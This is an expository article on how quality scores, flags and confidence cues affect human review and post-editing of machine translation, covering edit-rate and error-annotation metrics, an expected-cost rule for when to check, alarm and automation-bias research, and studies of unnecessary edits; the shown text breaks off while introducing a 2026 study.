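# How quality and confidence cues change the checking and editing of AI-generated text

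## Quality cues, post-editing and the measurement of effort

People who review AI-generated text often see quality cues alongside it, which indicate how good the text is likely to be. A cue can be a score, a coloured flag, a highlight on certain words or a statement of confidence. Cues are meant to help reviewers spend less time on passages that are probably sound and more on the others. Researchers have studied the effect of these cues most closely in translation, where professionals correct machine output every day and software can record how long they take and what they change. Other experiments use chatbot answers and computer code.

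A machine translation system might render the German sentence "Die Sitzung beginnt am Dienstag um neun Uhr morgens" as "The meeting begins on Tuesday at nine in the morning", which is accurate and reads naturally. One reviewer might accept it at a glance. A more careful reviewer might compare it with the German before accepting it. A third might change "begins" to "starts", and perhaps move the day to the end, without improving the sentence. All three end up with a usable translation, but they put in different amounts of effort.

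If the system had written "Thursday", the English would read just as well, but people would miss the meeting. A serious error of meaning like this is called a critical error, and only a reviewer who checks the German will find it. Several experiments insert such errors to test whether reviewers notice them.

### Post-editing and its two levels

Post-editing is the correction of a machine translation until it meets a required standard. The translator has to understand both the source sentence and the machine's translation, identify any errors, work out how to fix them and make the changes (O'Brien, 2022, *How to deal with errors in machine translation*). The number of changes depends on the standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017) distinguishes full post-editing, which aims at a text comparable to a human translation, from light post-editing, which aims only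 at a "merely comprehensible" text.

The Translation Automation User Society, an industry body, provides more detailed guidelines. In both light and full post-editing, the editor should keep as much of the raw output as possible and make sure that nothing has been omitted or added. Light post-editing doesn't require correcting style or restructuring a sentence just to make it flow. Full post-editing also requires correct grammar, syntax, terminology, punctuation and formatting.

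The line between the levels is less clear in practice. O'Brien points out that organisations may differ over which fixes are essential, and that nobody has said how to measure "merely comprehensible". In one of her examples, teachers "could be training to integrate" languages in "early learn settings". Two quick changes would fix the sentence. An editor following the light guidelines would probably make neither, because the meaning is clear, but the full guidelines require both.

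So nobody can call an edit necessary or unnecessary without naming the standard. A preferential edit replaces acceptable wording with wording the editor likes better, as when "begins" becomes "starts". Over-editing means making more changes than the standard requires, and under-editing means leaving errors that it requires the editor to correct. The same two changes to the "training" sentence can therefore be over-editing in one job and the minimum required in another.

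ISO is revising its standard. According to Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, the revision keeps the two levels, but the customer's specifications determine which one applies. The German standards body DIN (2026) published the draft in September. Its title is widened from machine translation to "non-human translation output", which includes text from large language models. The draft also has an annex on machine quality estimation.

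### Where cues come from and what they look like

Quality estimation (QE) is the automatic prediction of how good a translation is without a human reference translation to compare it with. This makes it usable in ordinary work, where no such reference exists.

One way to build a QE system is to train a model on translations that people have already scored. The model predicts a score from the source sentence and the translation, and training adjusts it until its scores come close to the human ones. CometKiwi is a widely used system of this type. Another approach is to prompt a general-purpose language model. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) traces this approach back to prompts that had GPT models give a score, and to later ones that had a model mark each error with its type and severity.

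A third method uses the translation model's own uncertainty and needs no human scores. Such a model writes a sentence piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) ran the model ten times, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and measured how much the probability of each piece of the translation varied between runs. They then highlighted words with unstable probabilities. For comparison, they also used XCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had marked.

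Uncertainty does not always indicate error. A translation model may assign "begins" and "starts" about the same probability when either would do, and may assign "Thursday" a high and stable probability when the word is wrong. Highlights based on uncertainty can therefore mark good wording and miss errors. Trained estimators make mistakes for different reasons. They have learned from a limited set of human judgements and may be used on text unlike anything in it.

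The same assessment can reach the reviewer in several forms. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give the example of an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" that a system translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" A quality estimation (QE) system might give this translation a score of 25%, or mark the faulty words. The system in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses a single list of detected errors to mark words and to score each segment (the unit of text that the software handles at one time, often a sentence). If it detects no errors in a segment, it labels the segment error-free.

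These are the forms that matter for reviewing, with the Tuesday sentence as the example:

| Form of cue | What the reviewer might see |
|---|---|
| Binary flag | Green for probably fine, red for probably faulty |
| Letter grade | A, B or C |
| Percentage | A quality score of 90% |
| Word highlight | A coloured background behind "begins" |
| Numerical confidence | "I am 90% confident that this is correct" |
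| Verbal hedge | "This is probably right, but check the day" |

A sentence label is a flag, grade or percentage for a whole segment. The experiment in *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow* (Liu, Dai and Li, 2025) used letter grades from the Chinese translation platform YiCAT, which indicate how much work a segment needs. An A means minimal editing, a B moderate editing, and a C extensive editing or a fresh translation. Numerical confidence and verbal hedges are more common with chatbots, where they often come from the same model that wrote the answer.

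The two percentages in the table are easy to confuse. A confidence of 90% means that about ninety of every hundred answers with that figure should be correct. A quality score of 90% is a grade for the sentence and does not imply a 90% chance that the sentence is free of errors.

Any cue can raise a false alarm by flagging good output, such as a red mark on the Tuesday sentence, or miss a real error, such as a green mark on the Thursday sentence. Designers turn a score into a flag by choosing a cut-off, and a stricter cut-off produces more false alarms and fewer misses. Misses become more serious when a cue replaces the reviewer. The Conference on Machine Translation, WMT (2026), which runs yearly contests for QE systems, added a task this year in which systems must pick out error-free segments that can go to readers without further human work.

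### Counting edits with HTER

The usual way to put a number on editing is HTER, short for human-targeted translation edit rate. It is the number of word edits made to a machine translation divided by the length of the edited version:

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ words in the edited version

A shift moves a run of neighbouring words to another place and counts as one edit, regardless of the run's length or how far it moves. The count is the smallest number of edits needed to turn the machine's version into the final one.

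The Tuesday sentence has ten words, not counting the full stop. If the reviewer accepts it, HTER is 0. If the reviewer changes "begins" to "starts", that is one substitution in ten words, and HTER is 0.1. Changing "Thursday" to "Tuesday" in the faulty version is also one substitution in ten words, so HTER is again 0.1. The score is the same for a change of taste and for a correction that saves people from missing a meeting. A reviewer who rewrites the good sentence as "The meeting starts at nine in the morning on Tuesday" has made one substitution and one shift, for an HTER of 0.2, twice the score for correcting the critical error.

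Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), who introduced HTER, tried to keep unnecessary edits out of the measure. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* starts from the problem that comparing machine output with an independent human translation counts harmless differences as errors. In its example, a machine wrote "this week the Saudis denied" where the human translator had "Saudi Arabia denied this week", and it left out the word "American" before the name of a newspaper. The machine's sentence was fluent and had nearly the right meaning, but it was four edits away from the 13-word reference, a rate of 31%. Snover and colleagues therefore had people edit the machine's own output and coached them to make as few changes as possible, so that each change was, as nearly as the editors could manage, necessary. Working post-editors get only the general advice to keep what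 they can, so an HTER computed from their files mixes corrections with preferences.

The divisor also differs. Snover and colleagues divided by the average length of the existing reference translations, because an editor could otherwise lower the score by writing a long sentence. Later studies commonly treat the edited version as the reference, as *Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019) does, and so divide by its length.

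A serious error can have a low HTER. Scarton and colleagues give the example of a product review that should begin "Do not buy this product" but whose machine translation begins "Do buy this product". Inserting one word corrects it. In their opposite example, any reader can understand a clumsy line about a six-hour battery, but it needs at least five edits. For this reason, Liu and colleagues argue that predicting quality and predicting editing effort are separate tasks, even though computer scientists call both quality estimation.

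### Scoring quality by marked errors

To find out whether an edit improved a translation, someone has to judge the translation. The two main procedures ask people to mark errors in the text. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained annotator marks each faulty stretch of words, gives it a category such as accuracy or punctuation, and rates it as minor or major. Each error lowers the score, and Lavie and colleagues give the general rule as one point off for a minor error and five for a major one. The fuller scale in *REBEAL* (2026) deducts 25 points for output that does not translate the source at all and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error.

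MQM distinguishes between the two edits in the example, while HTER does not. If the annotator rates the wrong day as a major error, changing "Thursday" to "Tuesday" recovers five points, but changing "begins" to "starts" recovers none because "begins" was not an error.

*Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a simpler procedure, ESA, so that annotators would not need training in the MQM categories. Annotators mark the faulty words and the severity of each error, but not its type, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. In the version that Lavie and colleagues describe, 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. In the newest variant, from *Contrastive ESA* (2026), annotators see several translations of the same passage together and score them by how much work remains. A score of 85 or more means that the text needs little or no proofreading, while 45 to 60 means that it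 is usable only after substantial revision.

Developers train QE systems on judgements of this kind, and researchers use the same judgements to check whether post-editors have improved a text. The judgements are partly subjective, and two annotators can disagree about whether an awkward phrase is a minor error or no error.

### Time, keystrokes and attention

Edits are only part of the effort in post-editing. O'Brien credits the researcher Hans-Peter Krings with the now standard practice of dividing it into temporal, technical and cognitive effort.

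Temporal effort is the time the work takes. Researchers often express it in seconds per word so that they can compare long and short sentences. This measure matters most to whoever is paying, but it can include interruptions such as phone calls. Sarti and colleagues therefore dropped every pause of more than five minutes from their logs, which removes long breaks but may also remove a long search for a difficult term.

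Technical effort is the physical work of typing, deleting and moving text. A key log captures more of this work than HTER, which compares only the first version with the last. A reviewer who changes "begins" to "starts" and then back again has an HTER of 0 but makes more than a dozen keystrokes. Key logs are also incomplete. The tool that Scarton and colleagues used, for example, recorded the keyboard but not the mouse.

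Cognitive effort is the effort of reading, comparing and deciding. No instrument records it directly, so researchers look for indirect signs. Pauses between keystrokes are the cheapest to measure, but researchers can't tell from a pause what the person was thinking about. Eye trackers record where the gaze rests, for how long, and how wide the pupils are. They are expensive and need steady light and a fairly still head. Researchers can also ask people to think aloud, but talking slows the work down.

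Reading is the part of the job most likely to go unrecorded, especially when it leads to no change. YiCAT records no time for a segment that the translator leaves unedited. To make the software store the time, Liu and colleagues told their participants to type a "1" at the end of any segment that needed no editing. Without a workaround like this, a reviewer could spend half a minute comparing the Tuesday sentence with the German and leave no record of it. Sarti and colleagues built an editor that logs when a person enters and leaves each text box and when they start and finish each document. But if someone reads a sentence without clicking into its box, the time is only included in the document's total.

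This gap is important for the study of cues because cues are meant to save people the work of reading good text.

### Unnecessary work and misplaced reliance

Reviewers can waste effort on good output through unnecessary checking, which is inspecting text that turns out to need no change, and unnecessary editing, which is changing it anyway. Unnecessary editing leaves evidence in the text, so a judge who knows the required standard can calculate what share of the edits the standard did not require. Checking is unnecessary only in hindsight, because a reviewer who compares "Tuesday" with "Dienstag" cannot know beforehand that the two will match. Whether such a check is sensible depends on how much effort it takes and how much harm a missed error would do.

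A cue may affect checking and editing differently. A green flag on the Tuesday sentence might lead a reviewer to stop comparing it with the source, which saves time and leaves HTER at 0 as before. Or it might stop a reviewer from replacing "begins", which lowers HTER but saves only a second or two of typing. An experiment that measures only edits would miss the first effect.

Over-reliance means following a cue or an output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means disregarding it when it is right. A reviewer who sees a green flag on the Thursday sentence and accepts the translation has over-relied on both. A reviewer who dismisses a red flag on the same sentence has under-relied on the flag and over-relied on the translation.

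If a reviewer rewrites a good sentence because of a false alarm, that is both over-reliance on the flag and under-reliance on the translation. If the reviewer looks again because of the red flag, finds nothing wrong and leaves the sentence alone, the false alarm has caused one unnecessary check but has not harmed the text.

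## When an imperfect cue should change how much a reviewer checks

Whether a sentence has a green flag or a red one, a reviewer can choose to compare it with the source or skip the check. The better choice depends on how likely the sentence is to be faulty, how much effort a check takes and how much harm an uncorrected error would do. A short calculation shows how to weigh these factors, but people often don't act in line with the result. Research on alarms in cockpits and control rooms helps to explain why.

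### The cost of checking and the cost of skipping

Let p be the chance that a sentence contains an error, given the cue the reviewer sees. Let d be the chance that a reviewer who checks a sentence containing an error finds and fixes it. Let c be the time a check takes and L the loss from a missed error, both measured in seconds of work. L includes the time someone will spend repairing the damage later, plus the working time the client would pay for to avoid any other harm.

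If the reviewer skips the sentence, the expected loss is p × L. If the reviewer checks it, the cost is c plus the expected loss from errors that survive the check, which is p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when

c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c

The left side is the loss that a check can be expected to prevent.

The value of d depends on the kind of check. For the "Thursday" error, it is close to zero if the reviewer reads only the English. Comparing the two languages takes longer but has a much higher d. A word highlight, such as a mark on "Thursday", may also make the check quicker and more likely to succeed.

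Checking can also lead to needless edits. Once reviewers are reading a good sentence closely, some will change "begins" to "starts". Let u be the expected cost of such edits for each good sentence checked. If a reviewer alters one good sentence in four and each change takes 40 seconds, u is 10 seconds. A sentence is good with probability 1 − p, so a check now pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × u

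Solving for p gives the threshold above which the reviewer should check:

p > (c + u) ÷ (d × L + u)

A cue helps a reviewer decide what to check only if it puts some sentences above this threshold and others below it. If flagged and unflagged sentences are both above it, the reviewer should check everything, as they would without flags.

### A worked example with 1,000 sentences

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 machine-translated sentences are faulty, and that a cue flags 80% of the faulty sentences and 10% of the good ones, or 80 faulty and 90 good. About 47% of the flagged sentences are then faulty (80 of 170), compared with 2.4% of the unflagged ones (20 of 830).

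If a check takes 20 seconds and always succeeds (d = 1), a missed error wastes 600 seconds, and reviewers make no needless edits, the threshold is 20 ÷ 600, or 3.3%. The error rate is far above this for flagged sentences and below it for unflagged ones, so the reviewer should check the 170 flagged sentences and skip the rest. This takes 57 minutes instead of more than five and a half hours. Twenty errors get through, but they are expected to waste less time than checking the remaining sentences would take.

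If a missed error adds 1,800 seconds, the threshold falls to 1.1% and the reviewer should check everything. The cue is as accurate as before, but skipping the unflagged sentences would now nearly double the total time. If a missed error again adds 600 seconds and needless edits add 10 seconds per good sentence checked, the threshold rises to 4.9%, which strengthens the case for skipping.

The table compares three policies by the total seconds lost to checks, needless edits and missed errors. It also repeats the example for a better translation system that gets 20 of the 1,000 sentences wrong.

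| Faulty sentences | L | u | Threshold | Check all | Check flagged only | Check none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 0 | 3.3% | 20,000 | **15,400** | 60,000 |
| 10% | 1,800 | 0 | 1.1% | **20,000** | 39,400 | 180,000 |
| 10% | 600 | 10 | 4.9% | 29,000 | **16,300** | 60,000 |
| 2% | 600 | 0 | 3.3% | 20,000 | **4,680** | 12,000 |
| 2% | 1,800 | 0 | 1.1% | 20,000 | **9,480** | 36,000 |
| 2% | 600 | 10 | 4.9% | 29,800 | **5,660** | 12,000 |

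In the first row, skipping a flagged sentence loses the reviewer about 260 seconds on average. Checking an unflagged sentence wastes only 5 or 6 seconds on average, because the check takes 20 seconds and prevents an expected loss of about 14.

### Why better output makes flags less credible

With the better system, the same cue flags 16 of the 20 faulty sentences and 98 of the 980 good ones. Only 14% of the flagged sentences are faulty, down from 47%. But only 4 of the 886 unflagged sentences (0.45%) are faulty, so the reviewer should skip them even when missing an error loses 1,800 seconds.

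What a cue implies about a sentence depends on how common errors were to begin with, which is called the base-rate effect. The cue flags faulty sentences eight times as often as good ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of an error by eight, whatever the error rate. If 10% of sentences are faulty, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9. If 2% are faulty, it raises them only from 1:49 to 8:49. The absence of a flag divides the odds by 4.5, which leaves very little risk when the odds were already low.

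The cue works exactly as before, though a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in six out of seven flagged sentences may conclude that it has got worse. The flags are still worth checking, because 14% of flagged sentences are faulty, which is well above all three thresholds in the table. With a threshold of 3.3%, flagged sentences are worth checking unless fewer than about 4 in 1,000 of all sentences are faulty, and unflagged sentences need checking too once more than about 13% of all sentences are faulty.

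For the same reason, overall accuracy is a poor guide to a cue's usefulness. The cue in the example is right about 89% of sentences when 10% are faulty and about 90% when 2% are, but its flags are much less reliable in the second case. A cue that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate in that case. A single accuracy figure, such as the 80% threshold researchers have proposed for word highlights, therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer should act on a flag or check less when there isn't one.

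The example assumes that the cue still catches 80% of errors after the translation system improves. That may be optimistic, since in records from working projects, QE appears weaker on output from the best systems. If the cue caught only half of the 20 errors, 1.12% of the unflagged sentences would be faulty. With L at 1,800 seconds, that is just over the threshold, so the reviewer should go back to checking everything. Better output therefore makes skipping more reasonable only if the cue still catches a large enough share of the remaining errors.

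### How people respond to alarms and to silence

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety equipment set alarm thresholds very low so that the equipment misses as few critical events as possible. Most alarms are therefore false, and operators may respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry wolf phenomenon.

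A designer of translation cues faces the same choice. Suppose that a stricter cut-off lets the cue catch 19 of the 20 errors in the better system's output but also makes it flag 40% of the good sentences, so that fewer than 5% of flags are correct. If each missed error adds 600 seconds, the total time nearly doubles, from 4,680 to 8,820 seconds. If each adds 6,000 seconds, the stricter cut-off reduces the total from 26,280 to 14,220 seconds. But that saving assumes that reviewers keep checking each flag properly after finding that almost all of them are false.

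*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning when it appears, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when there is no warning. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can cause engine failure. A pilot complies by dealing with the ice when the warning comes on, and relies on the system by not worrying about ice the rest of the time. "Reliance" is narrower here than in "over-reliance", which also covers following a false alarm.

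A reviewer complies with a cue by checking the sentences it flags (red) and relies on it by leaving the unflagged ones (green) alone. Under the expected-cost rule, compliance should depend on the share of flags that are right, and reliance on the share of unflagged sentences that are good. So more false alarms should mainly weaken compliance, and more misses should mainly weaken reliance. But false alarms can also weaken reliance, because they take good sentences out of the unflagged group. In the first example, a cue that flagged 40% of good sentences instead of 10% would raise the error rate among unflagged sentences from 2.4% to 3.6%, just above the threshold.

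Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two responses are independent. Thirty-two students tracked a drifting target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Three of the four groups had an aid that gave a spoken alert when the gauge left its safe range. For one group the aid was perfect. For another it raised 32 false alarms in 80 trials but never missed a failure, and for the third it missed 32 of 40 failures but never raised a false alarm. The students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

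Misses did not affect compliance. Students responded to the miss-prone aid's alerts in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as with the perfect aid. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds, probably because they checked the gauge first. False alarms also reduced reliance. Even before any alert, students with that aid tracked the target worse than students with the perfect one, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge even though the aid never missed a failure. They also did worse at detecting failures than the group whose aid missed most of them.

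If reviewers behave in the same way, a cue with many false alarms will waste their time on flagged sentences and lead them to recheck unflagged ones. The comparison calls for caution because each group had only eight students, false alarms were extremely frequent, and the screen showed after every trial whether the response was correct. Reviewers seldom get such feedback. They discover a false alarm when they check the sentence, but if they skip an unflagged sentence, they may never learn that it contained an error. False alarms may therefore damage their trust in a cue while its misses go unnoticed.

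The evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants looking for road hazards ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds. The paper also cites driving-simulator experiments in which people complied with warnings about equally often despite different false-alarm rates.

People can also keep responding to a cue that has no value. In Meyer's *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), students sorted signals in a simulated production task using a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students were judging. Word highlights are similarly part of the text under review, so they may be harder to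 ignore than a label in the margin.

### Complacency and automation bias

People may distrust an imperfect aid, or they may trust it too much. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on two forms of excessive trust. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and it occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to let a decision aid replace one's own search and judgement. It leads people to fail to act because the aid gave no alert (errors of omission) and to act on wrong advice (errors of commission). Parasuraman and Manzey found both forms in experts as well as novices, so experience alone may not protect a professional translator.

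Their account predicts that reviewers will overlook errors the cue misses (omissions) and act on its false alarms (commissions), for example by rewriting a good sentence. False alarms can also lead the same people to ignore the cue, which is known as the cry wolf effect. Dixon and colleagues' students were slow to respond to the aid that raised many false alarms, but still wrongly agreed with 35% of its false alarms.

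Experiments on cancer screening show how a cue can draw attention away from areas it doesn't mark. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants searched breast images with software that marked suspicious areas. They missed far fewer cancers when the mark was in the right place, but relied too much on the marks overall. When participants used the software only to confirm their own decisions, they missed 21% of cancers, compared with 32% when they used it interactively, and they raised no more false alarms. These figures come from two separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed. Showing reviewers of AI-generated text a cue only after they have checked every sentence might make reviewing safer, but it would save little time.

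An uncorrected error is not enough to show that a reviewer was complacent. In the first example, a reviewer who skips the unflagged sentences makes the best choice even though 20 errors get through. The same reviewer would be checking too little if each missed error led to a loss of 1,800 seconds. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends describing compliance and reliance as observable behaviour, without assuming a cause such as trust or complacency. This suits the study of reviewing, because a reviewer may skip a sentence out of carelessness or to make sensible use of time.

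### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI advice use the term "appropriate reliance" for following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A simple measure is the percentage of cases in which people do so. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this gives the advice credit for decisions that people would have made anyway. In their procedure, each person decides alone, sees the advice and then decides again. Two ratios describe what happens when the advice differs from the first decision:

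Relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Suppose a reviewer judges sentences as faulty or good before seeing any flags. On 20 sentences, the reviewer is wrong and the cue is right. The reviewer changes their mind about 6 of them, so relative AI reliance is 0.3, and the other 14 cases are under-reliance. On another 20, the reviewer is right and the cue is wrong. The reviewer keeps their original judgment on 14, so relative self-reliance is 0.7, and the other 6 cases are over-reliance. Both ratios would be 1 if the reviewer could perfectly distinguish when the cue was right from when it was wrong.

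Schemmer and colleagues tried the procedure with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's prediction. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong half the time. Relative AI reliance was 30% without highlights and 39% with them, a borderline significant difference. Relative self-reliance was 72% without highlights and 69% with them, not a significant difference. The highlights seem to have reduced under-reliance without clearly increasing over-reliance. Because they explained predictions rather than marking likely errors, the result doesn't carry over directly to quality cues.

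An overall rate of appropriate reliance can hide whether people are able to tell good advice from bad, because when most advice is right, they can improve the rate just by following it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers presented the advice. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the researchers found no sign that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

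Schemmer and colleagues' ratios are difficult to use for post-editing for two reasons. First, post-editors normally see the machine's translation, and often the cue, before they have formed a judgement. An experimenter could hide the cue until the post-editors have judged the sentence, but by then they have already done the check that the cue might have saved. Second, the ratios give equal weight to errors with very different consequences. Relative self-reliance falls both when a reviewer gives in to a false alarm and when a miss leads the reviewer to drop a correct objection. In the worked example, the false alarm might add half a minute of work and the miss ten minutes or more.

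In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure mistakes by how much they reduce the expected payoff. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always makes the choice with the highest expected payoff. Part of the shortfall can come from following the AI too often or too seldom, which they call reliance loss. The rest, discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases.

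The same division applies to checking. A reviewer in the first example who checks 170 sentences at random does the right amount of checking but finds only about 17 errors. Checking and missed errors together then take 53,200 seconds instead of 15,400, and the whole difference comes from choosing the wrong sentences. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 spends 4,600 seconds more than necessary, all from checking too much. Improving the cue, or helping people use it, could reduce the first kind of loss. To reduce the second, reviewers may need permission to skip sentences.

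Outcome-based measures like HTER can miss checks that change nothing. *RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism for tasks such as drone monitoring, and uses eye tracking to estimate whether people verified the AI's messages.

### When the reviewer doesn't know the numbers

The main objection to the expected-cost rule is that reviewers rarely know p or L. A translator may see a green flag without knowing how often green sentences are wrong or what the client will do with the text. The translator may also be liable for any error, however unlikely. If they could lose a client over a missed error while the time saved mostly benefits the agency, they have good reason to check everything.

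The decision doesn't require exact figures. In the first example, skipping the 830 unflagged sentences saves 16,600 seconds and lets 20 errors through, so it is worthwhile if catching an average error is worth less than 830 seconds of checking, or about 14 minutes. With the better translation system, the break-even point is about 74 minutes. A client may not know exactly what catching an error is worth but still be sure that it is far above or below the break-even point.

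An organisation can estimate p by having someone check a random sample of unflagged sentences. If about 90 sentences are checked and none contains an error, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3.3%. For a threshold of 1.1%, it would need about 270 sentences without an error. The sample would have to be much larger if the true rate were close to the threshold. If the true rate were 2.4%, for example, the organisation would need roughly a thousand sentences to show that it is below 3.3%. But a wrong decision near the threshold does little harm per sentence, as in the first example, where it wastes 5 or 6 seconds.

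Liability is harder to deal with. An average can hide a rare but disastrous error, such as a wrong dose in a patient leaflet, so L has to reflect the worst plausible errors as well as the common ones. A sample also becomes outdated when the translation system or subject matter changes. An organisation can respond by sampling again, excluding high-risk texts from skipping, and accepting written responsibility for the sentences it tells reviewers to skip. An individual translator who has no sampling data and bears the whole risk can do none of this. A green flag is then a weak reason for the translator to check less, and checking every sentence may be the correct way to apply the rule.

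## Studies of edited texts: how many changes are unnecessary

The worked example assumed that reviewers needlessly change one in four of the good sentences they check. Researchers have studied how common such changes are in post-edited texts whose editors saw no quality cue. Their figures are a baseline for the claim that a high quality score prevents preferential edits, since a score can prevent only the edits that people would otherwise make.

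### Classifying each change

For every change, an analyst asks whether the new wording is correct and whether the machine's wording was wrong. If it was wrong, the change was necessary. The Tuesday sentence can illustrate all four combinations:

| | Necessary change | Unnecessary change |
|---|---|---|
| **New wording correct** | "Thursday" to "Tuesday" | "begins" to "starts" |
| **New wording incorrect** | "Thursday" to "Wednesday" | "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" |

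The analyst also looks for errors that the editor left in place.

Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, used this method on the work of five translation students. The students edited a Finnish machine translation of a 385-word English text explaining how readers can send material to the BBC. The researchers asked for light post-editing, but with correct grammar.

The analysts counted 679 edits in 1,715 words. About 91% of the edits were correct, but 235 of these were unnecessary, which the paper reports both as 34% of all edits and as 38% of the correct ones. Another 36 unnecessary edits introduced an error, bringing the unnecessary share to 40% of all edits.

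The analysts judged 80% of word-order changes and 70% of deletions unnecessary, but only a minority of insertions, word substitutions and changes of word form. The first two rates are high partly because Finnish word order is fairly free and a subject pronoun such as "you" is optional, since the verb ending already shows who is meant. One in ten deletions removed information that the text needed.

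The students differed widely. One edited 169 words and made the most unnecessary edits that introduced errors. Another edited only 89 and had the highest share of correct and necessary edits, but also accounted for more than half of the group's missed corrections. Koponen (2016), in *Machine Translation Post-editing and Effort*, had already found that post-editors differ in how fast and how much they edit.

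An earlier thesis, *Translating the post-editor* (de Almeida, 2013), classified a lower share of changes as preferential, 16% to 25% depending on the language pair. The post-editors failed to make an essential change in 11% to 15% of cases and introduced an error in about 5%.

### Three older kinds of translation system

*A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections* (Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin, 2019) extended the Finnish study to 33 students and compared three kinds of translation system. A rule-based system applies grammar rules and dictionaries written by people. A statistical system combines words and phrases according to how often they correspond in existing translations. A neural system uses a neural network trained on existing translations. Every student edited some output from each system.

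Correct but unnecessary edits made up 61% of all edits to the rule-based output, 35% of those to the neural output and 26% of those to the statistical output. The table also shows the unnecessary edits that introduced errors and the number of edits per 100 words analysed.

| System | All edits | Necessary | Unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 45 | 16 | 29 |
| Neural | 43 | 27 | 16 |
| Statistical | 42 | 30 | 12 |

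The rule-based output needed little more than half as many corrections as the statistical output, but the amount of editing doesn't reflect this difference, because the students edited the output of all three systems about equally. The rule-based system's Finnish was often correct but stilted. For example, it translated every subject pronoun in the English, and the students deleted many of them. They also often changed its plural forms of "you" to singular ones.

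These percentages describe output from the systems of the time. The neural system came from a 2016 competition, and it left the English words "of of the" and "very" in the middle of one Finnish sentence. Current systems rarely make such obvious mistakes, so editing their output is a different task.

### Is over-editing a reaction to machines?

People over-edit human translations too, so distrust of machines may be only part of the reason they over-edit machine translations. Many translators work with a translation memory, a database that suggests stored translations of similar sentences. Mellinger and Shreve, in *Match evaluation and over-editing in a translation memory environment*, observed that professional translators tended to over-edit these suggestions. They attribute this to a mismatch between the suggestion and the translator's own idea of the best translation.

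In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues gave 15 professionals English texts with Czech translations to edit. Most of the translations came from 13 machine translation systems, but some were existing human translations. The software displayed both kinds the same way, and the researchers told the participants only that a translation might be human or automatic.

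The professionals spent about 3.2 seconds per word on the human translations and between 4.1 and 8.3 on the machine translations, depending on the system. They also changed the human translations less. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the edited human translations averaged 0.90 and the edited machine translations 0.75. Among the machine systems, better output generally led to fewer changes but not reliably to faster work.

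The researchers then gave 17 other professionals the edited texts for a final review, along with some unedited human and machine translations. They asked these reviewers to correct only true errors and ignore their own preferences. The reviewers still changed the unedited human translations more than the unedited machine translations (similarity of 0.87 versus 0.92) and spent longer on them (5.3 versus 4.0 seconds per word). But the machine translations had the worse average score when the reviewers rated the errors they found.

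Zouhar and colleagues did not classify the changes as necessary or unnecessary, and the human translations did contain some errors. Only one person edited each version of a document at each stage, so differences between editors may have affected the comparison. Even so, the amount of editing did not match the severity of the errors the reviewers themselves reported.

Distrust of machines therefore can't be the only cause of over-editing, though it may contribute. Researchers could measure any effect by giving two groups the same translation and telling one group that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did.

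Whether a quality cue reduces needless changes depends on why people make them. A green flag may reassure people who doubt that a sentence is correct. But someone who changes "begins" to "starts" may already know that "begins" is correct and prefer the other word. A green flag gives that person no new reason to leave the sentence alone, unless it also signals that the client doesn't want such changes.

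### Missed errors and needless changes in fluent output

Studies published in 2026 find that post-editors change acceptable text while leaving errors in place. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) had GPT-5.0 translate a British newspaper editorial into French twice. They asked only for a translation in one prompt, and in the other they also asked for natural-sounding French with varied vocabulary and sentence structure. Twelve master's students then did a full post-edit, six on each version.

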